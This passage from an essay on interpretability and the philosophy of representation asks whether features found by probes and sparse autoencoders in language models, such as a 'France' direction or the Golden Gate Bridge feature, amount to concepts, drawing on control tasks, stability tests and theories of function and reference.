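Ronge and colleagues also compared five coffee features within layer 18. For each feature, they chose ten terms to fit its label, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for a feature about cafés. By their measure, only two of the five lists activated the matching feature more than the other four.

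Ronge and colleagues selected these examples because they had too few resources to test a representative sample, so we can't tell from the study what share of labels are wrong. The problem may also be the label rather than the feature. The feature in layer 29 could be an excellent detector of "coff". Since people write about coffee far more often than coffins, a labeler who looks at a handful of examples will probably see only coffee.

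### An undemanding account of having a concept

Suppose a France vector has none of these faults and is active in nearly all texts about France and almost no others. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) gives an account on which this would be part of having a concept. He calls the account undemanding because it ties concepts to abilities and requires neither consciousness nor mental states. Following Frege, he distinguishes a concept's extension, which is everything that falls under it, from its meaning. A network's activation patterns show that it has the extension. To have the meaning, the network must also represent some inferential relations, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has fur.

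So even on this account, detection is only part of having a concept. The model would also have to connect France with being a country or being in Europe.

Räz, who writes about image networks, thinks there is evidence that they learn such relations, some of it from a method called network dissection. Researchers took a network that had learned to classify scenes, found the part of each image that most activated a neuron, and compared it with objects that a separate program had outlined. One neuron matched airplanes, although the network had learned only to name scenes such as airfields and hangars. If the same airplane detector helps the network recognize several kinds of scene, the network has learned something about how airplanes relate to those scenes.

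But it is hard to know whether the neuron detects airplanes, because the outlining program has a fixed list of objects and the best match on it could still be wrong. Räz suggests that the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane. He compares this to W. V. Quine's argument that the same observations are compatible with several interpretations of a word.

The other methods he reviews have related problems. Feature visualization generates an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. It doesn't need a list, but a person still has to interpret the image, and the image also depends on the constraints researchers impose to make it look natural. Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, is closer to how researchers find a France vector. The user trains a linear probe to separate examples of a concept from random counterexamples, and the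 method measures how well the probe's direction aligns with the vector for a class the network predicts. Users can test any concept, but they have to supply examples of it.

Räz concludes that all these methods rely on partial extensions, and a partial extension doesn't determine a meaning. For example, a hundred sentences containing "coffee" can't show whether a vector represents coffee or the token "coff". Adding sentences about coffins would settle that question but leave others open. He recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses, and building artificial datasets with labels for intermediate things such as body parts and textures. Both would rule out some wrong interpretations, but more than one interpretation would remain.

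He also finds almost no methods for studying how a whole set of concepts shares the space inside a network. Adding a color word to a language changes which colors its other words cover. If something similar happens in a language model, what the France vector covers could depend on which other countries have their own vectors, and testing one vector at a time would miss this.

### Pigeons that sort photographs

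Psychologists had much the same argument about animals. In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck a key only when they saw a photograph with a person in it. According to a later summary by Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), the birds learned quickly and could also sort photographs they had not seen before. In other experiments, pigeons could still do this when the pictures were upside down, and could tell apart two pictures that differed only in whether they contained a person.

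Colin Allen and Marc Hauser objected in 1991 that an animal can sort things without having a concept of them. They wanted evidence of a representation that goes beyond the perceptual cues the animal uses for sorting. Ants, for example, carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to oleic acid, a chemical that dead ants give off, and they will also carry out a live ant that smells of it. Nick Chater and Cecilia Heyes raised a more basic doubt in 1994, which called for a better theory more than for evidence of another ability. Theories of concepts were mostly about people, who have language, and Chater and Heyes argued that it was unclear what it would mean for an animal without language to have a concept.

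Later work gives some support to the suspicion about cues. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) think pigeons probably reduce complicated pictures to a few visual features. In another experiment, pigeons still could not tell after 49 sessions whether a dot was inside or outside a closed curve, a task that is easy for people but has no obvious local cue. They learned the task to a limited degree only after training in which the inside of the curve was red at first.

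Zentall (2008) takes the opposite view, that animals can learn many kinds of concepts, probably through processes similar to those in people. Some of the better evidence comes from tasks in which an animal has to report whether two pictures are the same or different, because no feature of either picture alone gives the answer. People also rely on cues when they recognize things by how they look, so the objection has to be that the animal has nothing beyond the cues.

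The feature for "coff" fits that objection well. But in one way the pigeons had a better claim to concepts than a typical candidate vector, because they did the sorting themselves. When a probe or an SAE sorts a model's activations, it may be doing some of the sorting rather than the model.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe learns from labeled examples, so it can do well by memorizing them. To measure this memorization, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt, 2019) proposed giving each word a random label, so that "cat" might always be 4 and "ran" always 9. Researchers train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model has had no chance to learn them, so any success should come from the probe. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. If a probe got 95% on parts of speech and 90%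 on the random labels, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and the 95% would be weak evidence that the model itself represents parts of speech.

Hewitt found that popular probes of ELMo, an older language model, were not selective. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their order. Probes of ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes of its second layer, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

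Barez and colleagues take low selectivity to mean that we can't tell what the probe relied on. It doesn't show that the model lacks the information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to choosing probes by their selectivity, because this favors probes that are bad at memorizing, and a more powerful probe may give a better estimate of what the activations contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on the control task's random labels depends only on the probe. That accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one.

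More recent probes often pass such checks. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), small models learned tasks such as tracking whether a count was odd or even. On that task, probes with shuffled labels stayed at about 50%, while the real ones reached at least 99.97%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

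A France vector usually comes from a linear probe, which has less room to memorize than a more complex one, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) points out. Memorization is therefore a reason to run a control, but not to distrust every probe. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a failed linear probe shows only that the property can't be read linearly at that place in the model. Even a selective probe yields only what Joshi and colleagues call an association.

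### Features from networks that have learned nothing

An SAE has no labels to memorize, but its features can still reflect something other than what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A separate language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which tokens in other examples activated it.

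In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a control where every token got a new random vector each time it appeared. (In the smallest models, the random versions did score lower.)

A likely reason is that a random network receives the same embedding every time "coffee" appears. If the layers roughly preserve the differences between embeddings, an SAE can find a coffee direction in a network that has learned nothing about coffee. Heap and colleagues offer this only as one possible explanation, but it fits their finding that features of the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety. A feature that is active only on the token "France" is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything about France, however well its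 label predicts when it is active.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the SAE instead of the model. Their three baselines fixed the SAE's directions at random values, kept the directions close to random values, or fixed at random the weights that determine when each feature is active. They trained the rest of each SAE as usual, mainly on activations from Gemma 2 2B. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when single features served as probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 in tests of editing.

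The baseline that keeps directions "close" to random values still leaves room for learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to that starting point. In a space with this many dimensions, almost any target is nearly at right angles to the starting point. The results show that the scores are poor at distinguishing good SAEs from bad ones, but they don't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

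Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. All four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, called TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs found the most common directions and missed the rare ones. They would probably have missed a direction that was active in one sample out of 10,000, like France in the earlier example.

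### Features that change from one training run to the next

If an SAE finds features that belong to the model, training it again from a different random start should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once by comparing the directions the SAEs read and once by comparing the directions they write. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, using SAEs with about 33,000 features, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, using SAEs with 131,000.

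Many of the unshared features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to small groups of letters inside longer words. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should treat SAE features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model uses.

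A larger study gives a more favorable picture. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and checked how often the features of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. By this measure, 52.2% of features were stable and 9.8% were unstable. Removing unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. Substrings were mentioned in the labels of 38.9% of unstable features, compared with 11.3% of stable ones.

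The same test also distinguished a trained GPT-2 from a random one. The share of stable features fell sharply in the random network, although the features' labels could still score well. This is a good reply to Heap and colleagues, because an untrained network fails the test. Shani (2026) suggests in *From Found to Designed* that tests of this kind are one way to separate concepts that a model encodes from features that only correlate with a probe.

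Changing the type of SAE or how it is trained can reduce the instability. An older type, which limits active features with a penalty instead of fixing their number, had only 0.3% unstable features and 81% stable ones. However, it captured 83.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.2% for the TopK type in the main experiment. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this loss by pooling features from many SAEs, keeping the ones that recurred most often and training briefly again. It is not yet clear whether a single training run can do as well. Training for longer still left about 8% of features unstable.

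They also argue that unstable features are often not noise. If a model uses several directions that lie in one plane, two SAEs might both find the plane but describe it with different pairs of directions, since many pairs can describe the same plane. This is roughly what happened in artificial data the researchers built, where features in a shared plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, too, the subspace that contained one SAE's unstable features accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs.

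This reply is a better defense of the SAE than of the France vector. If only the subspace recurs, there is no special reason to identify any single direction in it with France. The subspace is also very large. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features took up 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, or about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768. Finding the same region that often is evidence of some structure in the model, but it provides very little information about any one country.

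Stability doesn't guarantee that a feature is correct, either. TopK and a close relative, BatchTopK, were almost equally stable on GPT-2. But when Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 of their artificial directions equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered three directions. The two studies used very different data, so the comparison is only suggestive. Recurrence also can't show what a feature detects. A feature for the token "coff" could recur whenever researchers retrain the SAE, because the token appears in the same texts each time, and it could get the label "references to coffee" in every run.

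## Representing something: being used by the model and being able to be wrong

The feature that is active on "coff" is a poor detector of coffee, but it would be odd to say that the model mistakes coffins for coffee. If the feature is there to detect those four letters, it is right on both "coffee" and "coffin", and only its label is wrong. To call an activation a mistake, we have to know what the feature represents, and we can't learn that from a correlation, however strong.

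Correlation is also a very easy condition to meet. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures it as mutual information:

$$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z).$$

Here $R$ is the state of the vector and $z$ is whether the text is about France. $H(R)$ is the uncertainty about $R$, and $H(R \mid z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know $z$. Fewer than 1% of the earlier France vector's activations were correct, but knowing whether it is active still removes about 41% of the uncertainty about whether a text is about France.

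Mutual information is also symmetric. A text about France carries exactly as much information about the vector as the vector carries about the text. Representation isn't symmetric, since a map of Toronto represents Toronto but Toronto doesn't represent the map.

### Being used by the model

Yetman therefore adds three conditions. A state $R$ of a system represents $z$ if all of the following hold:

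1. Information: $R$ carries information about $z$.
2. Exploitability: the system can use this information.
3. Behavior: using it enables robust behavior related to $z$, meaning behavior that survives small changes in the circumstances.
4. Role: $R$ plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behavior.

He argues that the four conditions together are enough, and leaves open whether each is necessary. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink for a driver, because nothing the driver does has to do with ink. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with the map is using it, but not its information about streets. Similarly, if removing the France vector only made a model worse at telling dogs from horses, the vector would have a causal role but wouldn't represent France.

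One of Yetman's main examples is a transformer trained on Othello moves, from which simple classifiers could read "my stone" and "your stone". In one experiment, researchers left a quarter of the game tree out of the training data, and 99.98% of the model's moves in ordinary games were still legal, which memorized games can't explain. In another, researchers added a vector that changed a square from "yours" to "mine", and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. So the model was using the directions the classifiers had found.

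Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers a different link between a model and the world, where relations among internal states mirror relations among things. For example, some cells in a rat's brain are active when the rat is in particular places, and cells for neighboring places tend to be active together. In some language models, the vectors for color words like "violet" and "turquoise" are arranged a little like the colors themselves. But with enough states and things, some such match can almost always be found, so Williams asks two further questions.

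The first question is whether later processing is sensitive to the internal structure. Differences in color between neurons might happen to mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's color. The second question is whether the match between the internal structure and the world explains the system's success. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the brain uses the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't explain how the frog catches flies.

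Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that adding a certain vector in some layers turned an answer of "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector on other prompts could turn "China" into "Beijing", though in 37% of cases it had no effect. Williams treats this as a hint that models are sensitive to relations between vectors. The result doesn't show that the model does well because of the actual capitals rather than the habits of people who write about them.

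Beckmann and Queloz attribute both requirements, a causal role and a contribution to success, to Yetman and Williams. But Yetman explicitly rejects the second. If a driver always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round, he still has a map of Toronto even though he gets lost every time. This is a good objection to requiring success each time a system uses a representation, but it has less force against Williams, who ties success to the task that shaped the system. People make maps because maps usually help them find their way, even if one driver misuses his.

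### Being able to be wrong

Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be wrong. If a fog machine fills a room, someone may falsely believe there is a fire, but the fog itself isn't a false report. Cells in the visual cortex that detect edges can make an error of their own, by becoming active where there is no edge. This happens with the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which people see the edges of a triangle that nobody drew. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) hold that nothing counts as a representation unless it can go wrong in this way. Jacqueline Harding's three criteria for representation in language models also include the possibility of misrepresentation, along with information and use.

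Yetman leaves out the condition that a representation must be able to be wrong. He imagines a map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map, so misrepresentation doesn't always explain failure. But the example only works because the map is wrong about the side streets, so it assumes that maps can misrepresent. It does show that we can't find errors just by looking for bad results.

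We therefore need a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on how each case turns out. The most popular proposal among philosophers of biology is the selected-effects theory of function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because pumping helped earlier animals survive, which is why animals still have hearts. The noise is a side effect. A cell likewise has the function of detecting edges if it exists because detecting edges was useful. Such a cell misrepresents when it is active without an edge. A detector can have its function even if it is often wrong, since an animal that often sees predators where there are none may be better off than one that misses a single real one.

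Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training gives the states inside a model such functions, because training is also a process of selection. Their main argument concerns post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. In one common method, people choose the better of two answers, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they chose. If people prefer accurate answers, training reinforces internal states that help the model get facts right. If training kept a France vector for this reason, the vector would have the function of tracking France, and it would be a mistake for it to be active in a text about Belgium. The vector would still have this function if the model sometimes made things up, because the function depends on why training kept the vector.

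People who give a model feedback reward what they believe, which may not be true. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model trained only to predict text succeeds when it produces "Warsaw" as the capital, because that is what people still write. On his account, a model trained on feedback about accuracy fails if it gives the same answer. But if the people giving the feedback hadn't heard the news either, they would have rewarded "Warsaw", so perhaps training only selected for agreeing with them.

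Defenders can point to frogs, which snap at small dark flying things. Evolution kept this habit because those things were usually flies, so a frog that catches something inedible has made a mistake, even if its target looked like a fly. Approval might be related to truth as looking like a fly is related to being one. The comparison is imperfect because a frog that swallows a pellet stays hungry, so evolution selected for catching actual food, whereas post-training selects for approval, and raters approve of a convincing falsehood as much as a truth. The argument is therefore strongest for facts that the raters can check, which surely include the capital of France.

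Training feedback applies to whole answers and changes a huge number of weights at once. So even if the model as a whole has the function of giving accurate answers, it doesn't follow that training kept this particular direction because it tracks France. Researchers would still have to show that the direction helps produce accurate answers about France.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a second argument, which they call more controversial, about pre-training, the stage in which a model only learns to predict the next token. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing descriptions. The Othello model is their best case, since the legal moves depend on the state of the board. They expect models to do this only in limited areas, because ordinary text doesn't follow strict rules as a game does.

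Williams is more cautious. He takes the task of a purely pre-trained model to be producing likely text, because pre-training doesn't discourage a false continuation when it is the most likely one. But he thinks part of such a model could still represent real capitals. For example, to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, a model might start from the correct capital and then move away from it.

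### Whether text alone can fix reference

All of this assumes that a model trained on text can have states that are about France and not just about the word "France". Emily Bender and Alexander Koller challenged that assumption in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Its replies may make sense to the other person, but the octopus has never seen a coconut, so it has nothing to connect the signal for "coconut" to coconuts. A language model seems to be in the same position.

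Coelho Mollo and Millière call the problem of explaining how vectors that a model only does arithmetic on could refer to things in the world, without people interpreting them, the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five things that researchers mean by "grounding" and argue that only one of them, a link between a representation and the thing itself, would solve the problem. Linking the word "coconut" to images of coconuts, for instance, connects one representation to another, and we would still have to explain what connects the images to coconuts. For the same reason, they deny that a model needs a camera or a body to refer to things, or that having one would be enough.

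Their positive case starts from the fact that people who have dealt with the world wrote the text. A model is connected to France through those people, but we are also connected to many things only through other people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium and can still think about it. They add a thought experiment of their own, in which implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a model learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its data would be very rich, but it would still be learning from recordings rather than directly from the world. If learning from records rules out reference, it should rule it out here too. Many people would find that hard to accept, though a determined skeptic could accept it.

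Williams sees a problem with relying on the indirect link, at least if it has to be a correlation. People write about things that are absent, long past or made up, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. This is less of a problem if a word only needs the right history, but then what it refers to depends mostly on that history. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the separate possibility that models could be just as successful without referring to anything, in which case their success would be no reason to believe that they refer.

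An experiment that Williams proposes is probably the best way to make progress on this. Word statistics don't always match the facts about capitals. "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with Abuja. So researchers could alter the activations in one layer to match the real capitals more closely, and then alter them to match the word statistics more closely. If the first change helps the model more, the model was relying on the match with the capitals. Helping would mean more probable answers for a purely pre-trained model, and truer answers for a model trained on feedback about accuracy.

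A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues came fairly close to showing that text had fixed reference to particular places. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and then pushed the activations toward or away from the correct location. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only a little. But Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the results could be explained by which words occur together. Williams also points out that they scored answers by truth, although both models had only learned to predict text. So text alone may be able to fix reference, but existing experiments don't show that it has done so for any particular place.

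### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known candidate for a vector that represents a particular thing is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on the model's residual stream about halfway through the network and found millions of features. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one was active for many kinds of reference to the Golden Gate Bridge, including "the colored bridge in SF", references in other languages, and pictures. It activated most strongly only when the bridge appeared in the text or image. Because the model could take images as well as text, we can't use this feature to determine whether text alone is enough for reference.

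Templeton and colleagues then changed the feature's strength. When asked "What is your physical form?", the model normally answered that it had none because it was an AI. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange color, towers and cables. It also kept returning to the bridge in conversations on other subjects. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, under the name Golden Gate Claude. Other features had similar effects. For example, turning up a feature for the brain sciences changed the model's choice of the most interesting science from physics to neuroscience.

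These results show that later layers respond to the direction, which was not true of the colors of neurons. The responses also fit the questions. When asked about its physical form, the steered model gave physical details instead of just repeating the name of the bridge. Yetman thinks the steered features appear to meet all four of his conditions, though he doesn't go through them one by one.

The strength of the steering is a reason for caution. In superposition, feature directions overlap slightly. Suppose the bridge direction has a cosine of 0.1 with another feature's direction, and both features normally reach about the same maximum. Holding the bridge feature at ten times its maximum then adds $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ times the maximum along the other direction, as if the other feature were fully active. With thousands of such overlaps, it is hard to know how much of the effect comes from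 the bridge feature. And since the bridge feature never gets near this strength in normal use, we may learn little from the effect about what the feature does at normal strength.

Steering also doesn't show that the feature helps the model. The steered model was worse at answering questions, and its most famous answer was false. To show that the feature helps, researchers would have to turn it off in texts about the bridge. If it does help, the model should get worse at predicting those texts and at answering questions about the bridge, but remain about as good with other bridges. Harding suggests a useful control for such edits: checking that probes for other properties still give the same results afterwards.

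Beckmann and Queloz also see the steered answer as a reminder that concepts can be misapplied, since the model applied "Golden Gate Bridge" to itself. But the researchers caused this error by steering the model. Pressing the test button on a smoke alarm produces a false alarm only because the alarm already has the function of detecting smoke. Likewise, the steered answer misuses the feature only if the feature already has the function of representing the bridge, so the answer can't be evidence that it does.

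### When the feature is active for the Brooklyn Bridge

Suppose the feature is active in a text about the Brooklyn Bridge. This is a mistake if the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, but correct if it represents famous bridges. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of this problem, which is to explain what makes a state represent cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things.

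A weak activation might not be a mistake on either view. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the strength of a feature for an individual thing measures how relevant that thing is to predicting the text. If so, a weak activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature could just mean that a comparison with that bridge is a little more likely than usual. The hard case is when the feature is as active for the Brooklyn Bridge as it normally is for the Golden Gate Bridge.

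On the selected-effects theory, whether the feature's activity for the Brooklyn Bridge is an error depends on why training produced the feature. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model learns to distinguish the Brooklyn Bridge from the Golden Gate Bridge only if this improves its predictions. It probably does, since texts about the Brooklyn Bridge tend to mention New York and texts about the Golden Gate Bridge tend to mention San Francisco. If the feature developed because it helped predict texts about the Golden Gate Bridge in particular, its activity for the Brooklyn Bridge is an error, like a frog's snapping at a pellet. If it developed because it helped predict texts about any famous bridge, there is no error.

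Since a model's training is hard to reconstruct, we also want to know what the model does with the feature now. If the activation makes the model more likely to put the Brooklyn Bridge in California or describe it as orange, the model is treating it as the Golden Gate Bridge. If the activation only makes the model more likely to mention cables, traffic and tourists, "famous bridge" is a better description of the feature. If the feature becomes less active after the text mentions Manhattan, that would look like a correction.

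Researchers could adapt the experiment Williams proposes for capitals to this case. They would test two separate edits to the feature, one making it active only for the Golden Gate Bridge and the other making it equally active for all famous bridges. If the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the first edit should improve the model's performance and the second should harm it, and the reverse should happen if it represents famous bridges.

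The results might also be mixed. One later component could respond only to strong activations and retrieve facts about San Francisco, while another could respond to weak ones and retrieve facts about bridges in general. There might then be no single answer to what the feature represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers have worried too much about this kind of indeterminacy, and that theories of content should be judged as scientific explanations. That seems reasonable for explaining behavior, but it means the same activation could count as a mistake when we explain one answer and as correct when we explain another.

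The "coff" feature is an easier case because suppressing it stopped the model from producing "coffin". This is good evidence that the feature is for the token and that the mistake was in the label.

### From representing to understanding

Beckmann and Queloz go further and argue that features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge amount to a form of conceptual understanding. They start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how things are connected. Text refers to the bridge in countless ways, such as "San Francisco's most famous landmark", and a model predicts text better if it connects them all to one internal representation. The feature seems to be such a representation, since it responds to many descriptions and affects what the model produces. If training has also given the feature the function of tracking the bridge, the model can apply it correctly or incorrectly.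 They conclude that the model has something that works like a concept, at least according to some theories of concepts.

The main objection is that a state can have a large effect on a model's output and still lack most of what a concept provides. A simple text generator could have a dial that makes "Golden Gate Bridge", "orange" and "cables" more likely. Turning the dial up far enough would make every text about the bridge, but nobody would say that the generator understood what a bridge was. The feature in Claude is more impressive because descriptions of the bridge also activate it. But a model with a detector connected to a dial might still be unable to combine the bridge with a new property, or to infer from the bridge's closure that drivers need another route.

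Beckmann and Queloz can reply that conceptual understanding is only the lowest of their three levels. Knowing facts that connect concepts comes next, followed by grasping the principles behind those facts. The disagreement is then about whether anything can be a concept before it takes part in thoughts and inferences. Evans would have denied that it can. Others who think models have representations claim less than Beckmann and Queloz. Yetman takes no position on whether the representations are concepts, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think grounding is probably not enough for understanding.

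It is also unclear whether one representation connects all the descriptions, because a single feature often splits into several narrower ones when researchers train an SAE with more features. A larger SAE might have found one feature for pictures of the bridge and another for its name. Williams and colleagues think there may be no uniquely correct way to divide up a network and that the best division depends on what researchers want to explain. But the argument for conceptual understanding requires the model itself to treat the picture and the name as the same thing. Steering can't establish this, because the components that cause an answer can differ from the ones that stay the same across formats.

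## Staying the same across wording, format and language

Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference depends on "rabbits" meaning the same thing in both premises. If it meant the animal in the first and the Volkswagen Rabbit in the second, the conclusion would still be true, but the premises would no longer support it. Anything that reasons with concepts must therefore be able to use the same concept more than once. Put most simply, this requirement, which we can call invariance, is that a concept has to be the same item every time it occurs.

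Two thoughts can refer to the same thing without using the same concept, as the names "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" showed. *Thought coordination as concept identity* (2026) quotes William James, who in 1890 called our sense of thinking about the same thing again "the very keel and backbone of our thinking". In an example from *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, someone strongly suspects that a childhood acquaintance named Emmanuel is Emmanuel Macron. Even if this person becomes convinced, the identity will never seem as obvious to them as the fact that two thoughts about rabbits are both about rabbits. To combine their memories of the boy with their knowledge of the president, they need the extra premise that Emmanuel is Macron.

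Extra premises can't connect every pair of mentions. If we needed a premise to connect the rabbits in the first premise with the rabbits in the second, it would itself mention rabbits twice, and we would need more premises to connect those mentions to the original ones, and so on without end. At some point, a system has to treat two occurrences as the same without first concluding that they are.

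### Identical, similar or read in the same way

In a transformer, the vectors for "rabbits" in the two premises soon differ because their contexts differ. Whether they still count as the same depends on the standard we use.

The strictest standard is identity. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, write $f(x)$ for a network's representation of an input $x$, and $T$ for a set of changes to the input that preserve the concept, such as translating it. The representation is then invariant if

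$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } t \in T.$$

Hardly any vector in the middle of a transformer will meet this standard exactly, so researchers usually settle for similarity, which they measure with the cosine. If A is the same item as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C, but similarity doesn't always carry over in this way. If A and B have a cosine of 0.8, and so do B and C, the cosine of A and C can be as low as $2 \times 0.8^2 - 1 = 0.28$. Over a long chain of reasoning, a series of vectors, each similar to the one before, could drift a long way from where it started.

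A later part of the model might also respond in the same way to two vectors that are not similar. For example, $(1, 3, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 3)$ have a cosine of only 0.1, but a component that reads just the first number gets 1 from both. Similar vectors can also produce different responses. The vectors $(10, 0.5)$ and $(10, -0.5)$ have a cosine of 0.995, but a component that checks whether the second number is positive gives opposite results for them.

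The inference about turtles depends on whether the part of the model that produces the conclusion uses both rabbit vectors in the same way. But most of the evidence consists of cosine similarities, which are much easier to measure.

### Two ways to choose attention heads

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tests invariance most directly. It studies relations instead of things like France. The seven relations link a word to its antonym (hot, cold), its category (apple, fruit), its effect (rain, wet), a synonym (big, large), a translation (house, maison), a past tense (run, ran) or a plural (cat, cats). Each prompt gives a few examples of one relation and then a new word. The model has to work out the relation from the examples, which is called in-context learning.

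The prompts came in three formats. Two were open-ended, one in English and one in French, with five examples per prompt. The third was multiple choice in English, with three examples per prompt, and the model had to answer with the letter of the right option. There were 50 prompts for each relation in each format, 1,050 in total. The researchers ran them on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and on Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B, all released in 2024.

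The researchers recorded the vector that each attention head writes at the last token of the prompt, then ranked the heads in two ways.

One ranking used activation patching to find the heads that cause right answers. A clean prompt might contain "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". A corrupted prompt replaces the example words with unrelated ones, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", so the model can no longer tell that it should give antonyms. The researchers took a head's average output $\bar a$ on clean prompts, put it in place of the head's output $a$ on a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ went up:

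$$\mathrm{CIE}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

CIE stands for causal indirect effect. Averaging it over all the corrupted prompts, relations and formats gives the head's score.

The other ranking used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, to find the heads that respond to the relation whatever the format. For each head, the researchers computed the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts, about 550,000 pairs in all. They put these cosines in a matrix $S_a$. A second matrix, $D$, contains a 1 for each pair of prompts with the same relation and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two:

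$$\mathrm{RSA}(a) = \rho(S_a, D).$$

An attention head scores well if its output for French antonyms is closer to its output for multiple-choice antonyms than to its output for French plurals. If all its multiple-choice outputs look alike, it scores badly.

Summing the outputs of the best $K$ heads gives a vector for each prompt. Opiełka and colleagues call this sum a concept vector when the heads come from the similarity analysis, and a function vector, a term from earlier work by Todd and colleagues, when they come from activation patching.

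### Different heads for the two jobs

The two rankings picked out mostly different heads. Their top fives had no heads in common in any of the four models. Their top 20s shared no heads in Llama 70B, one in Llama 8B, one in Qwen 72B and four in Qwen 7B. If a model used one format-independent representation of "antonym" to produce antonyms, both rankings should have picked out roughly the same heads.

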